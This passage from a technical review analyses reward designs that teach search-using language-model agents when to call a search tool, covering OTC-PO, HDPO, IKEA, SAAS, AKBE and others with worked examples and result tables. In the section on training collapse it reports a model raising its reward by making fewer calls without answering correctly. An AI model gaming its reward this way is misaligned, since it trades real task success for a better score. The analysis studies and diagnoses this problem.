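For GRPO, Wang and colleagues replace the fixed scale with a target $n$, their estimate of the fewest calls that the model needs to answer the question correctly. The estimate is the smallest number of calls in any correct rollout so far, and it falls if the model later succeeds with fewer. In full, the factor is

$$r_{\text{tool}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m = n = 0 \\ \cos\left(\dfrac{m\pi}{2m + c}\right) & \text{if } n = 0 \text{ and } m > 0 \\ \sin\left(\dfrac{f(m,n)\,\pi}{2n}\right) & \text{if } n > 0 \end{cases} \qquad f(m,n) = \frac{2nm}{m+n}$$

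The last case simplifies to $\sin(\pi m/(m+n))$, which equals 1 when $m = n$ and falls as $m$ moves above or below $n$. With a target of two calls, a rollout with either one or four calls gets 0.866, and a rollout with none gets 0. In principle, OTC-GRPO penalizes searching too little as well as too much.

In practice the penalty for too few calls almost never applies. The target is the minimum number of calls over correct rollouts, so a correct rollout cannot have made fewer. A wrong rollout can, but its correctness reward is already zero, so multiplying it by the penalty factor changes nothing. There are three exceptions. If the reward includes a format bonus, a wrong answer with too few calls loses some or all of it, which is a useful correction. If the training code compares a rollout with the stored target before updating the target, the first correct rollout to use fewer calls loses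 reward. And if a designer fixes $n$ in advance, for example as the number of facts in the question, a model that already knows one of the facts and skips that search gets less reward than one that looks it up.

With a plain outcome reward, only the loss of the correctness reward discourages guessing. A lucky guess also lowers the reward for later rollouts that search. Wang and colleagues keep the lowest target found during all of training, because they found this more stable. Once one rollout has guessed right without searching, $n$ is 0 for that question, and every later rollout that searches and answers correctly gets at most 0.866. If a guess is right 10% of the time, five guesses will include at least one right answer 41% of the time.

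### What OTC-PO gained and lost

Wang and colleagues trained agents from the base versions of Qwen2.5 on NQ and HotpotQA and compared them with their own reproduction of Search-R1. Accuracy is the percentage of exact matches.

| Model and algorithm | NQ accuracy | NQ calls | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 40.3 → 35.5 | 1.74 → 1.01 | 27.9 → 26.0 | 1.72 → 1.03 |
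| 3B, GRPO | 40.4 → 44.4 | 1.43 → 1.01 | 31.2 → 36.5 | 1.80 → 1.39 |
| 7B, PPO | 44.9 → 44.6 | 3.28 → 1.04 | 38.0 → 38.3 | 3.74 → 1.46 |
| 7B, GRPO | 39.9 → 44.4 | 1.70 → 0.99 | 34.1 → 36.6 | 2.11 → 1.01 |

The PPO agents' pattern on NQ also holds on HotpotQA, where the 7B agent kept its accuracy and the 3B agent lost about two points. The 3B model can answer fewer questions from memory, so skipping searches hurt its accuracy more, and it made fewer unnecessary searches to begin with.

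Both GRPO agents became more accurate while searching less, but the reward may not be the only cause. Wang and colleagues also changed the prompt to instruct the model to make every search call count. They report that GRPO training is less stable than PPO training and that their method considerably delays the collapse of GRPO training. Part of the gain may therefore come from comparing against an agent that trained badly.

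Agents with nearly equal accuracy can also get different questions right. On NQ, the 7B PPO agent with the penalty was right and the comparison agent wrong on 6.45% of questions, while the reverse was true on 6.92%. On another 86.2%, the two had the same result and the agent with the penalty made fewer calls.

The pattern by model size is the same on the five test sets not used in training. The 7B PPO agent improved on all five, by 0.5 to 3.7 points, while making roughly half or a third as many searches. The 3B PPO agent lost 0.6 to 2.3 points on four and tied on Bamboogle.

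The 7B agent trained with GRPO, which searched most sparingly, probably searched too little on multi-step questions. On 2WikiMultiHopQA it averaged 0.94 calls and scored 31.1, while the PPO agent averaged 1.87 calls and scored 36.3. On Bamboogle it averaged 0.78 calls and scored 25.0, against 1.83 calls and 39.1 for the PPO agent. The Bamboogle figures are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests that the test had only 64 questions and that the gap in scores is about nine questions.

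The constant $\alpha$ multiplies the whole reward, so it leaves the marginal rule unchanged, but it still affected training. With $\alpha = 2$, the 7B PPO agent's accuracy on NQ fell from 44.6 to 35.4 and its calls rose from 1.04 to 1.57. Wang and colleagues suggest that with a larger $\alpha$, a single call changes the reward too much for the model to learn from. The constant $c$ does change the rule. With $c = 1$, one search halves the reward for a correct answer.

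### When a penalty makes training collapse

Wang and colleagues also tried adding $r_{\text{tool}}$ to the correctness reward instead of multiplying. The result was unstable, and the model raised its reward by making fewer calls without giving correct answers. They report this in a footnote without figures, but their formulas suggest how it happens. With $c = 4$, a wrong answer with no searches gets a reward of 1, and a correct answer after four searches gets 1.5. A first search increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 0.134. If a half-trained model's searches help less than that, it can earn more reward by not searching, and then it gets no practice at searching.

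In a preliminary experiment, Tang and colleagues compared training with a fixed penalty on search calls throughout to training on an outcome reward. With the penalty, accuracy was lower, the number of search calls dropped sharply, and training collapsed at around step 250. They attribute the lower accuracy to the penalty suppressing searches that the model still needed.

Under GRPO, an ungated search penalty can reinforce itself. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time when it searches and 20% when it guesses. With four rollouts per question, all four are wrong in 13% of groups if the model searches and in 41% if it guesses. Each all-wrong group pushes the model to search less, which makes such groups more common. This mechanism fits both reports, but nobody has isolated it in an experiment.

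Collapse alone doesn't prove that a penalty was at fault, since GRPO runs sometimes collapse without one. The better evidence in Tang and colleagues' experiment is that the number of calls fell along with the accuracy. A gate doesn't remove the risk. Their full method also varies the penalty by question and delays it until a later stage of training. Without the delay, average accuracy was 40.9% instead of 45.8%, even with the gate.

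### Scoring accuracy and economy separately

Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026) built Metis, an 8B agent from Alibaba that answers questions about images and can run code, search for text or search for images. In *Act Wisely*, they argue that no weighting can work well under GRPO when a single reward combines correctness with a penalty on calls. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, most of the spread in reward comes from correctness, so dividing by the standard deviation shrinks a small penalty to almost nothing. A large penalty still has an effect, but it suppresses calls that hard questions need.

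The opposite happens when every answer is right, as in the earlier example of four rollouts, so a single λ is too weak in some groups and too strong in others.

Hierarchical Decoupled Policy Optimization (HDPO) computes two advantages for each rollout. The accuracy advantage compares all the rollouts in the group. The efficiency advantage compares only the correct rollouts, using a reward of $1/(T+1)$, where $T$ is the number of tool calls. Wrong rollouts get an efficiency advantage of zero, as do all rollouts if fewer than two are correct. If wrong rollouts were included in the efficiency comparison with a reward of zero, they would lower the average, and a correct rollout could look efficient even if it made many calls. The training loss weights the accuracy advantage by 1.0 and the efficiency advantage by 0.15.

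The table applies this to the groups of four rollouts used earlier to explain GRPO. It leaves out the clipping of updates and any format reward, and sums the two advantages using HDPO's weights.

| Rollout | Calls | All correct: λ = 0.01 | All correct: HDPO | A wrong: λ = 0.01 | A wrong: HDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +1.41 | +0.24 | −1.73 | −1.73 |
| B | 2 | 0 | −0.03 | +0.59 | +0.68 |
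| C | 2 | 0 | −0.03 | +0.59 | +0.68 |
| D | 3 | −1.41 | −0.17 | +0.56 | +0.37 |

With a combined reward, D's extra call puts it 0.03 below B when A is wrong and 1.41 below B when all four are right. With HDPO, the gaps are 0.32 and 0.14, respectively. HDPO applies its weight of 0.15 after the division, so the weight does not cancel and can control the size of the gap, which λ could not.

Yan and colleagues also expect the model to naturally learn to answer correctly before it learns to be efficient. Few rollouts are correct early in training, so the efficiency signal is mostly absent at first and grows as the model improves.

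The paper compares four efficiency weights on the same model and data, using five sets of questions about images, charts and mathematics. Average accuracy, calculated from the paper's results, was 75.4 with a weight of zero, 76.5 with 0.10, 77.7 with 0.15 and 75.8 with 0.20. Accuracy was higher with a moderate penalty on tool use, but a slightly larger penalty lost most of the gain, so the useful range is narrow. The weight of 0.15 also looks best on the same tests that the paper uses to report its results.

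The headline claim is that tool use fell from 98% with standard GRPO to 2%, but the abstract describes these figures as rates of tool calls and the introduction as rates of redundant tool calls. The comparison of weights reports only accuracy. It includes runs with a separate efficiency signal and one with no efficiency signal, but none with a combined reward. It therefore supports penalizing tool calls in this setting, but doesn't test whether separating the signals works better than adding them. Although 36% of the training prompts were search-oriented, the tests are about reading images and solving problems, where the model can often see the answer in the picture. A text agent asked about an obscure person has no comparable source for the answer.

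*Doing More with Less Tokens* (2026) applies similar ideas to agents that fix software. Its efficiency signal depends on the share of rollouts in the group that solved the task, and a threshold determines whether the signal is active. It also clips negative advantages to zero for successful rollouts and positive advantages to zero for failed ones. In the table, this would raise D's −0.17 to zero, so training would no longer push down a correct answer because of the calls it used.

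### Rewards for searching more

Other researchers worried about the opposite failure, an agent that gives up after one poor search. Dao and Le (2025), in *ReZero*, added a reward for every search after the first. Lin and colleagues write it as a sum in which each further search earns less:

$$r_{\text{retry}} = \sum_{k=1}^{N_{\text{retry}}} \gamma^{k-1}$$

With γ = 0.5, for example, the reward is 1 for one retry, 1.5 for two and 1.75 for three. The model gets this reward only if it finishes with a complete answer between the required markers, which stops it from searching forever.

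However, the model gets this reward even when its answer is wrong. It also gets the full reward if it finds what it needs in its first search and then searches three more times. This works like an ungated penalty in reverse, because it rewards calls whether or not they help.

Dao and Le trained a 3B Llama model on questions about the Apollo 3 mission, with and without the retry reward. Both versions earned rewards for correct answers, format and retrieving the right passage. The best accuracy was 46.88% with the retry reward and 25% without it.

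The test set contained 32 passages, so if each supplied one question, the scores are 15 right answers against 8. Both are peak scores from unstable training runs. The agent with the retry reward peaked at step 250 and fell to 0% by step 450, while the other peaked at step 350 and fell to 0% by step 700. Dao and Le acknowledge the collapse and the use of a single narrow dataset. They also added noise to the search results during training, which made first searches fail more often than usual, and retrying helps most under those conditions. The experiment makes it plausible that a small model stops searching too early when search is unreliable, but it provides little evidence about how much extra searching to reward.

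In *Pangu DeepDiver*, Shi, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B model at Huawei to search the live web, where pages contradict each other and contain irrelevant material. They wanted it to search harder as questions got harder instead of settling for overconfident answers. Every successful rollout with a search earns an extra reward of 1.0 if no rollout without a search solves the question. Unlike the retry reward, this one requires both a correct answer and evidence that searching was necessary.

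However, the bonus should have little effect under the paper's own formula for GRPO. It applies only when every correct rollout in the group used search, so it raises the reward of all the correct rollouts from 1 to 2 and leaves the wrong ones at 0. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels this change. Groups with rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 1 and of 0, 0, 2 and 2 both have advantages of −1, −1, +1 and +1. The bonus can matter only by making correctness count for more relative to the format reward. A more effective version would have to reward some correct rollouts more than others or, like HDPO, apply a weight after normalisation.

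The choice of questions probably did more to encourage searching. One training question asks what a 125 cm tall adult pays for a Halloween night ticket at a Shenzhen theme park on a given date, which no model could be expected to answer from memory. Shi and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, four times on each training question, and it failed all four times on 31% of them. On such questions a first search greatly raises the chance of a correct answer, so even a penalty of 0.1 per call would seldom discourage it. On TriviaQA, where a 7B model can answer more than half the questions from memory, the same penalty would remove many searches.

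### Does free search stunt the model?

Expense is one reason to penalize search calls. Wang and colleagues also argue that free tools stunt a model's own reasoning. They took the term cognitive offloading from psychology, where it describes people handing mental work to external aids. Their argument needs several premises, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

It starts from the claim that agents trained on an outcome reward use tools for things they could do without them. The over-search measurements described earlier support this claim well, but the evidence for the further claim that larger models overuse tools more is weak.

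The argument also depends on a causal claim that a model which searches when it could reason gets less practice and ends up with weaker internal abilities than it would otherwise have had. Wang and colleagues did not test this. Their main example is one question that Search-R1 and both of their own agents answered correctly, Search-R1 with several uninformative searches and the OTC-GRPO agent with none. This shows that Search-R1 wasted calls, but not that its internal abilities suffered, which they could have checked by taking the search tool away from Search-R1 and the OTC-GRPO agent and comparing their answers. Tang and colleagues found that their model could answer more from memory as training went on. This is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that training with a search tool erodes what a model knows, but it is compatible with the weaker claim that the model's knowledge grows more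 slowly than it could.

Wang and colleagues also claim that penalising calls builds up internal reasoning, and go as far as equating minimising external calls with maximising internal reasoning. *AdaTIR* (2026) comes closest to testing this. It trained models, mostly on mathematics, with a tool penalty that depends on difficulty, then measured their accuracy with limits of zero to four tool calls. Its models did better than the comparison models even when they could make no calls, so the penalty had improved their unaided performance. The penalty also cut average tool calls by 22.1% to 97.6% at competitive accuracy. The paper describes its results on search questions as preliminary.

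The results for mathematics may not carry over to search. A model that can't run code can still work through the calculation, and should get better at that with practice, but it can't reason its way to an obscure singer's birthplace if it never learned it. For search agents, a penalty is more likely to make the model use facts it already knows instead of looking them up, which is useful but adds no knowledge.

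Wang and colleagues' own mathematics results are inconclusive. Their 7B agent solved 36.7% of the problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, both with and without the penalty, but with it the average number of code calls per problem fell from 2.1 to 0.7. On the 2025 problems, the penalty lowered the agent's score from 26.7% to 23.3%, a difference of one problem out of 30.

The argument's last step is that weaker internal reasoning harms a model's long-term generalisation and autonomy. The closest evidence is the test on five unfamiliar datasets, where the 7B PPO agent improved and the 3B PPO agent mostly got worse. Both agents could still search during that test, so it measures how well they combine memory and search. A model could do better because its internal reasoning is stronger or because it received fewer distracting passages, and the test doesn't distinguish between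 them.

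## Rewards that depend on what the model already knows

A flat penalty reduces the reward by the same amount for a search the model needed and for one it could have skipped. Several methods try to penalize only the unnecessary searches. A single rollout doesn't show whether a search was necessary, since a correct answer after two searches looks the same whether or not the model already knew the answer. These methods therefore estimate whether the model needed to search by comparing several attempts at the same question, often including attempts with the search tool switched off.

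### IKEA's reward, case by case

IKEA, a method from 2025, trains 3B and 7B models with GRPO. Its prompt tells the model to search only when it meets a clear gap in its knowledge, and adds that zero searches is preferable. For a rollout with $n$ calls in the correct format, the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + r_{kb+}\left(1 - \dfrac{n}{n_{\max}}\right) & \text{correct} \\ 0 & \text{wrong, } n = 0 \\ r_{kb-} & \text{wrong, } n > 0 \end{cases}$$

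Its designers set $r_{kb+} = 0.6$, $r_{kb-} = 0.05$ and $n_{\max} = 3$. (The survey by Lin and colleagues lists only the search-related terms, without the 1 for a correct answer.)

| Rollout | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct, no search | 1.6 |
| Correct, one search | 1.4 |
| Correct, two searches | 1.2 |
| Correct, three searches | 1.0 |
| Wrong, no search | 0 |
| Wrong, one or more searches | 0.05 |
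| Wrong format | −1 |

The value of $r_{kb-}$ is positive, even though the minus sign in its subscript suggests a penalty. A wrong answer suggests that the model lacked the knowledge, so the reward slightly favors searching for it.

This formula has no term for whether a search was necessary. Each search takes 0.2 off the reward for a correct answer, even when the model could not have answered without it. Need matters only because it affects the chance of being right. One search raises the expected reward if $1.35\,p(1) + 0.05 > 1.6\,p(0)$, where $p(n)$ is again the chance of a correct answer after $n$ calls. On the earlier easy question, where a search raises that chance from 0.8 to 0.9, the expected reward is 1.265 with the search and 1.28 without it. On the hard question, where the chance rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the expected reward is 0.32 with the search and 0.16 without it. If the chance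 of a correct answer is below 20%, a search raises the expected reward even when it doesn't improve that chance.

The 0.05 search bonus is deliberately small to prevent excessive searching, but under GRPO its size often makes no difference. If four rollouts are all wrong and two of them searched, those two get advantages of +1 and the others get −1, whether the bonus is 0.05 or 0.5. The bonus therefore pushes such groups towards searching, whereas an ungated search penalty pushes them towards guessing.

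IKEA accounts for the knowledge boundary through its training data. Before training, its designers have the model answer each question several times without search. They label a question easy if at least one answer is correct and hard otherwise, then train on equal numbers of each. They expected a model trained only on easy questions to stop searching, and one trained only on hard questions to search every time. The table shows their experiments with a 3B model.

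| Version | Accuracy | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 48.4 | 1.07 |
| No 0.05 bonus for failed searches | 45.8 (published as 43.2) | 0.89 |
| No search-related reward | 48.6 | 1.86 |
| Easy training questions only | 43.3 | 0.49 |
| Hard training questions only | 46.2 (published as 41.9) | 1.44 |

Two of the published averages appear to contain a data-entry error. Each includes a score below 1% on one test subset (0.21 and 0.35), among scores mostly above 20%. Neither score is possible, because each subset has 512 questions and one correct answer is worth 0.195%. They look like the fractions 0.21 and 0.35 entered as percentages, and the table corrects for this. After the correction, the bonus and the mixed data still help, but the gain from the bonus is about half as large as in the published averages, and the gain from mixed data over hard questions is about a third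 as large.

The search term removed 42% of the searches with almost no loss of accuracy. However, the 3B agent did not learn to tell easy questions from hard ones. It averaged 1.00 searches on easy NQ questions and 1.02 on hard ones, with the same figures on PopQA, so it seems to have learned to search once for every question. The two agents trained from base models behaved similarly. Only the 7B agent that started from an instruction-tuned model adjusted its searching to the difficulty of the question, averaging 0.56 searches on easy PopQA questions and 1.09 on hard ones. It averaged 50.1% accuracy with 0.91 searches, while a Search-R1 agent of the same size averaged 45.0% with 1.85. SEM, another 2025 method, also uses reinforcement learning to make models search more efficiently.

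### A bonus for the correct rollout with the fewest searches

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Searcher++*, reward economy instead of charging for calls. A correct answer of at most ten words earns 1, and a formatting error costs 2. Among the correct rollouts for a question, those with the fewest calls earn an extra

$$r_{\text{group}} = \min(2\sigma^2, \eta)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the number of calls across the question's rollouts and $\eta$ is a cap. If four correct rollouts make one, two, two and three calls, $\sigma^2$ is 0.5 and the one-call rollout earns a bonus of 1, unless the cap is lower. If all four make two calls, nobody earns a bonus, because the group gives no evidence that fewer would do.

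The rollout with three calls earns the same as those with two, so the bonus goes only to the minimum and doesn't distinguish among the rest. The bonus also isn't inflated in training, because the team used REINFORCE++, which normalizes advantages over the whole batch and so doesn't magnify a small difference within one question's group as GRPO does.

Song and colleagues also try to move the boundary by making the model memorize what it retrieves. The process has four steps:

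1. Before reinforcement learning, they train a separate rewriting model to answer questions from supplied documents without calling the search engine.
2. During training, they take the agent's correct rollouts and extract the retrieved documents.
3. The rewriting model uses those documents to write a line of reasoning that reads as if the facts came from memory, and the team keeps it only if the answer is right.
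4. The agent trains to reproduce that reasoning from the question alone, with a weight low enough that this objective doesn't dominate.

In the fragrance example, the agent would learn to state that Britney Spears was born in McComb, Mississippi, without looking it up.

The 7B agent averaged 55.2% on four multi-step test sets, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, and made 1.61 searches per question. R1-Searcher, trained without the bonus or the memorization, scored 52.9% and made 2.30 searches per question. The 4.3% gain the paper claims is relative, and the difference is 2.3 percentage points. The 7B agent's word overlap with the reference answers was slightly lower than R1-Searcher's (45.3 against 45.6). *Smart-Searcher* presents what appears to be the same method under another name.

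The team removed one component at a time. Searches increased most without the initial stage, in which the model imitated correct rollouts that used both memory and search. They rose from 1.74 to 1.96 on Bamboogle and from 2.06 to 2.49 on MuSiQue. Without the bonus, they rose to 1.91 and 2.37. Without memorization, they rose only to 1.84 and 2.09, so the agent was not replacing many searches with memorized facts. Memorization had more effect on accuracy than on searching. Without it, accuracy on MuSiQue fell by 3.4 points, or 17 questions out of 500.

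### Deciding before searching

In *AdaSearch*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) drop the penalty on the number of search calls, arguing that it doesn't distinguish necessary searches from unnecessary ones and needs careful tuning. They first train the model to answer each question under two prompts, one that forbids search and one that allows it, and reward correct answers under both. Then they sample several search-free answers to each training question and label the question "yes" if the share of correct answers reaches a threshold and "no" otherwise. In a second stage, the model reasons about whether it can answer from its own knowledge and receives a reward of 1 if its decision matches the label.

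In use, the model makes this decision first. If the answer is yes, it responds without the search tool. Otherwise, it switches to the search prompt. Users can read the reason for the decision, which the paper describes as important in fields such as medicine and finance. The paper reports far fewer unnecessary searches than Search-R1, with a small loss of accuracy.

This single decision doesn't suit a question that combines one fact the model knows with one it doesn't, although the model can still choose what to look up once it has the tool. *SOAR* (2026) works at a finer level, with a prompt that asks the agent to separate internal from external information after a search and state which it relied on. Another prompt has the model list what it knows as separate factual statements, which are used to check whether it named the source correctly.

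### SAAS and its three classes of question

SAAS, from Tang and colleagues, combines search-free attempts with a per-call penalty. The current model attempts each question four times without the search tool and four times with it. The results determine the question's class, which sets the penalty on correct rollouts.

| Class | Condition | Charge for a correct rollout |
|---|---|---|
| No search | At least two of the four search-free rollouts are correct | 0.05 for every call |
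| Needs search | No search-free rollout is correct, but at least one with search is | 0.05 for each call beyond the fewest in any correct rollout |
| Undetermined | Anything else | None |

The undetermined class contains questions that the model answered correctly without search exactly once and questions that all eight rollouts got wrong. Suppose the model never names Britney Spears's birthplace from memory, and its correct rollouts make two, three and three searches. The question needs search, so the first two calls carry no penalty and a third carries a penalty of 0.05. If the model had answered correctly without search in two attempts, the penalties for the same rollouts would be 0.10, 0.15 and 0.15.

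The two charges have almost the same effect under GRPO because SAAS normalizes advantages separately for the rollouts with and without the tool. Suppose all four rollouts with the tool are correct and make one, two, two and three calls. Their rewards are 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.85 if the question belongs to the no-search class, and 1.00, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.90 if it needs search. Every reward is 0.05 higher in the second list, so the differences between rollouts, and therefore the advantages, are the same. If the three-call rollout is wrong, the advantages under the two charges differ by less than 0.01.

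The correctness gate exempts groups with no correct rollout from the penalty under either rule. The classification therefore clearly changes the update only for questions with exactly one search-free success, which are not penalized. On all other questions, SAAS acts much like an ordinary gated penalty.

The penalty also can't teach the model to skip a first search unless some rollout with the tool already skips it. If all four rollouts search once and succeed, they all receive the same penalty, so it doesn't change the model's behavior. The search-free rollouts may help by giving the model regular practice at answering from memory.

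### Training for accuracy first

In Stage I, SAAS rewards the model only for the F1 score of its answer, so the model learns to use search without a penalty. When accuracy on held-out questions stops improving, Stage II adds the search penalties. Tang and colleagues found that the average number of searches then fell from about 2.0 to below 1.0, while F1 dipped briefly and recovered.

The table gives average results on the seven test sets for a 3B model.

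| Training | Accuracy | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 46.5 | 2.26 |
| SAAS | 45.8 | 1.13 |
| SAAS with charges from the start | 40.9 | 0.95 |
| SAAS with the boundary fixed before training | 42.8 | 1.07 |
| SAAS with a threshold of one search-free success | 43.1 | 1.05 |

Staging the penalty made the largest difference. Penalizing searches from the start saved another 0.18 searches per question but lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. This fits the earlier argument that a penalty can make a model stop searching before it has learned to search well.

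The evidence for updating the boundary is weaker. Fixing it in advance lowered accuracy by 3.0 points, but raising the threshold from two successes to three or four also lowered it by two to three points, to 43.7% and 43.0%. There is no obvious reason why accuracy should peak so sharply at two, and some of these differences may be variation between training runs. Tang and colleagues also compared the thresholds on the same seven test sets that they use for their main results, which favors the setting they chose.

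### What SAAS saved and what it cost

On the 7B model, SAAS made 0.97 searches per question and reached 48.7% accuracy. HiPRAG, which rewards each step of a rollout, made 2.19 searches and reached 49.8%. SAAS therefore made 56% fewer searches, and its accuracy was 1.1 points lower. The table also includes an agent that Tang and colleagues trained with an outcome reward alone. Each cell gives accuracy, then searches per question in brackets.

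| Test set | Outcome reward only | SAAS | HiPRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73.9 (2.26) | 74.0 (0.56) | 74.0 (2.04) |
| PopQA | 48.0 (2.40) | 47.4 (1.01) | 46.8 (2.03) |
| NQ | 48.3 (2.32) | 47.8 (0.74) | 56.0 (1.96) |
| HotpotQA | 57.6 (3.02) | 53.6 (0.96) | 57.3 (2.16) |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 49.2 (3.86) | 45.9 (1.18) | 43.5 (2.39) |
| MuSiQue | 25.3 (3.63) | 22.6 (1.30) | 23.8 (2.55) |
| Bamboogle | 48.8 (3.10) | 49.6 (1.02) | 47.2 (2.23) |
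| Average | 50.2 (2.94) | 48.7 (0.97) | 49.8 (2.19) |

SAAS makes 1.22 fewer searches than HiPRAG on NQ and scores 8.2 points lower, but the search penalty accounts for only about half a point of that gap. The agent that Tang and colleagues trained with an outcome reward alone made 2.32 searches and scored only 48.3%. The rest of the gap must come from other differences between their agents and the HiPRAG agent.

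The penalty hurt performance on questions that need several facts. SAAS scored 4.0 points lower than the outcome-only agent on HotpotQA, 3.3 lower on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 2.7 lower on MuSiQue. It made about one search per question on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from two articles, so it was probably searching too little on some of them. On single-step questions, it scored almost as well as the outcome-only agent.

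Averaged over all seven sets, SAAS saved about 130 calls for each correct answer lost, compared with 15 for the 3B agent that Wang and colleagues trained with PPO. On HotpotQA alone, SAAS saved about 50 calls per lost answer.

SAAS still searched on 45.9% of the questions that the model could answer from memory, compared with 100% under the outcome reward.

### Copying a good rollout instead of charging for a bad one

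Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement*, do not change the reward. Their on-policy method, AKBE, uses the model's current behavior to estimate the boundary of its knowledge. For each training question, it runs 16 rollouts with the search tool and eight without, then picks one for the model to imitate.

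| With search | Without search | Rollout to imitate |
|---|---|---|
| At least one correct | None correct | The correct rollout with the fewest searches |
| At least one correct | At least one correct | A random correct search-free rollout |
| None correct | At least one correct | A random correct search-free rollout |
| None correct | None correct | None |

The training loss is the usual GRPO loss plus a term that raises the probability of the chosen rollouts $y_q^*$:

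$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} - \lambda \sum_q \log \pi_\theta(y_q^* \mid q)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model's probability of writing that rollout, and $\lambda$ is a weight of 0.05. The weight is close to 1/16, so the single imitated rollout doesn't overwhelm the 16 that supply the GRPO update. AKBE can train the model to answer without searching even when the model searched in all 16 rollouts with the tool, the case where the SAAS penalty has no effect.

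On the multi-step sets, a 4B Qwen3 model trained with AKBE scored 46.8% with 2.60 searches per question, compared with 45.4% and 3.16 searches for the same model trained with GRPO and an outcome reward. The multiplicative penalty of Wang and colleagues reduced searches further, to 2.06, but accuracy fell to 41.3%. Across all seven sets, AKBE gained 1.85 points on average, about 0.7 of which came from Bamboogle, the smallest set. For every method, the team reports the checkpoint with the best average on the test sets, so all these scores are slightly inflated.

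Accuracy depended on the examples of necessary searching. When Chen and colleagues removed the imitation of economical search rollouts, only search-free examples remained, and accuracy fell to 43.6%, below plain GRPO. When they removed the search-free examples for questions that the model could answer with or without searching, accuracy hardly changed (46.5%), but the number of searches rose to 2.92.

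The team also tried a version that lowered the probability of the rollouts with the most searches while raising that of the preferred ones. It did better than GRPO between steps 80 and 140, then collapsed after step 150. They think good and bad rollouts share most of their search behavior, so lowering the probability of the bad ones gradually suppressed searching in general.

AKBE also tests whether the boundary needs updating. Taking its examples from a fixed, already trained model gave an accuracy of 45.8% instead of 46.8%, a third of the loss in SAAS.

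### Lucky guesses

AKBE counts a question as known if one search-free rollout in eight is correct, and IKEA uses a similar rule when it builds its training data. A guess can pass such a test. If the model guesses right with probability $g$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1 - (1-g)^k$, and the chance of at least two is

$$1 - (1-g)^k - kg(1-g)^{k-1}$$

With $g = 0.1$ and eight attempts, at least one succeeds 57% of the time and at least two succeed 19% of the time. The table gives the chance that a question counts as known under each of three rules.

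| Chance of a correct answer without search | One of eight (AKBE) | Two of eight | Two of four (SAAS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 57% | 19% | 5% |
| 30% | 94% | 74% | 35% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 96% | 69% |
| 80% | 100% | 100% | 97% |

With a threshold of one correct answer in eight attempts, a question the model gets wrong nine times out of ten will more often than not count as known. Adding attempts makes this worse unless the threshold also rises, because each attempt is another chance to guess right. A threshold of two excludes most questions the model gets right only 10% of the time, but it does little about questions with two possible answers. One of the AKBE paper's examples of harmful searching depends on when two people died. If the question only asks which of them died first, a model that knows neither date will pass the one-in-eight test almost every time.

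How often this happens depends on how many such questions the training set contains. Chen and colleagues checked this for AKBE. The questions that passed had an average of 5.0 correct search-free rollouts out of eight early in training and 5.2 late in training. About 18% of these questions had exactly one correct search-free rollout early and 17% late. Chen and colleagues conclude that the estimate is reliable and that the low weight of 0.05 limits the harm from the remaining cases.

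However, their figures also show that about a third of the questions that passed had fewer than four correct rollouts out of eight, so the model seems to be wrong more often than right on them without search. AKBE still trains it to imitate a search-free answer to these questions, and would do so even if all 16 rollouts with search had succeeded. If the imitated answer was a guess, the model also learns to write confident reasoning around a fact it doesn't have.

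A mistaken label does less harm in SAAS because the penalty is small and applies only to correct answers. If the model guesses right 10% of the time and succeeds 60% of the time with one search, then even with the penalty, searching earns an average reward of 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57, compared with 0.10 for guessing. Both methods re-estimate the boundary each time they use a question, so a lucky guess doesn't lower the target for the rest of training, as it can in the GRPO version of Wang and colleagues' reward.

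A threshold on the model's success rate without search cannot, alone, determine whether a search was necessary. A model that is right in three of eight attempts without search should search if searching makes it always right, but not if its success rate stays the same. The marginal rule described earlier needs the success rates with and without search, which these methods can estimate from rollouts they already run.

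### Why the boundary moves

The share of questions that Tang and colleagues' model could answer without search rose from 12.7% to 24.3% between steps 100 and 300. They attribute this to the model's growing ability. The model may have learned new facts, become better at recalling facts it already had, or picked up answers from the training data that also fit later questions.

A model could learn new facts from its own writing during training. Training ignores the retrieved passages, but if the model reads about McComb and then writes "she was born in McComb", a correct answer strengthens that association. This is probably a slow way to learn. Even when Song and colleagues added a separate training objective to make their agent memorize retrieved facts, the agent searched only slightly less.

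The evidence for improved recall is better. IKEA's designers also trained a 3B model without a search tool, so it never saw a retrieved passage. On PopQA, which they did not use in training, its accuracy rose from 56.1% to 70.1% on easy questions but only from 2.5% to 3.1% on hard ones. Easy questions are those the untrained model answered correctly at least once, so the gain was almost entirely on facts it could already produce some of the time.

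*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found a similar effect in GPT-OSS-20B, a larger open model. After reinforcement learning with a reward for the final answer, exact matches on TriviaQA rose from 36.5% to 63.6%. A looser recall measure rose less, from 60.1% to 70.0%, which suggests much of the gain came from giving the answer in the expected form.

Form may explain part of the rise in SAAS as well. Before any training, the 3B and 7B models correctly answered 22% to 28% of NQ and HotpotQA test questions without search, as judged by GPT-4. The 24.3% is within that range. The two measurements use different questions and perhaps different standards of correctness, but the model may only have regained an ability to answer directly that it had lost by step 100.

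Overlap with the training data is harder to rule out. Tang and colleagues trained on NQ and HotpotQA and report a single epoch of training, so the model probably saw each question only once and had little chance to memorize its exact answer. But different questions can depend on the same fact, and popular subjects come up repeatedly.

Chen and colleagues saw a smaller shift in a 7B model. Between the first 40 steps and steps 201 to 240, the share of questions it could answer both with and without search rose by 4.2 points, an increase they call knowledge internalization. The share it could answer only without search fell over the same period, so the total share answerable without search rose by less than 4.2 points. Some of the apparent internalization was therefore the model getting better at using search.

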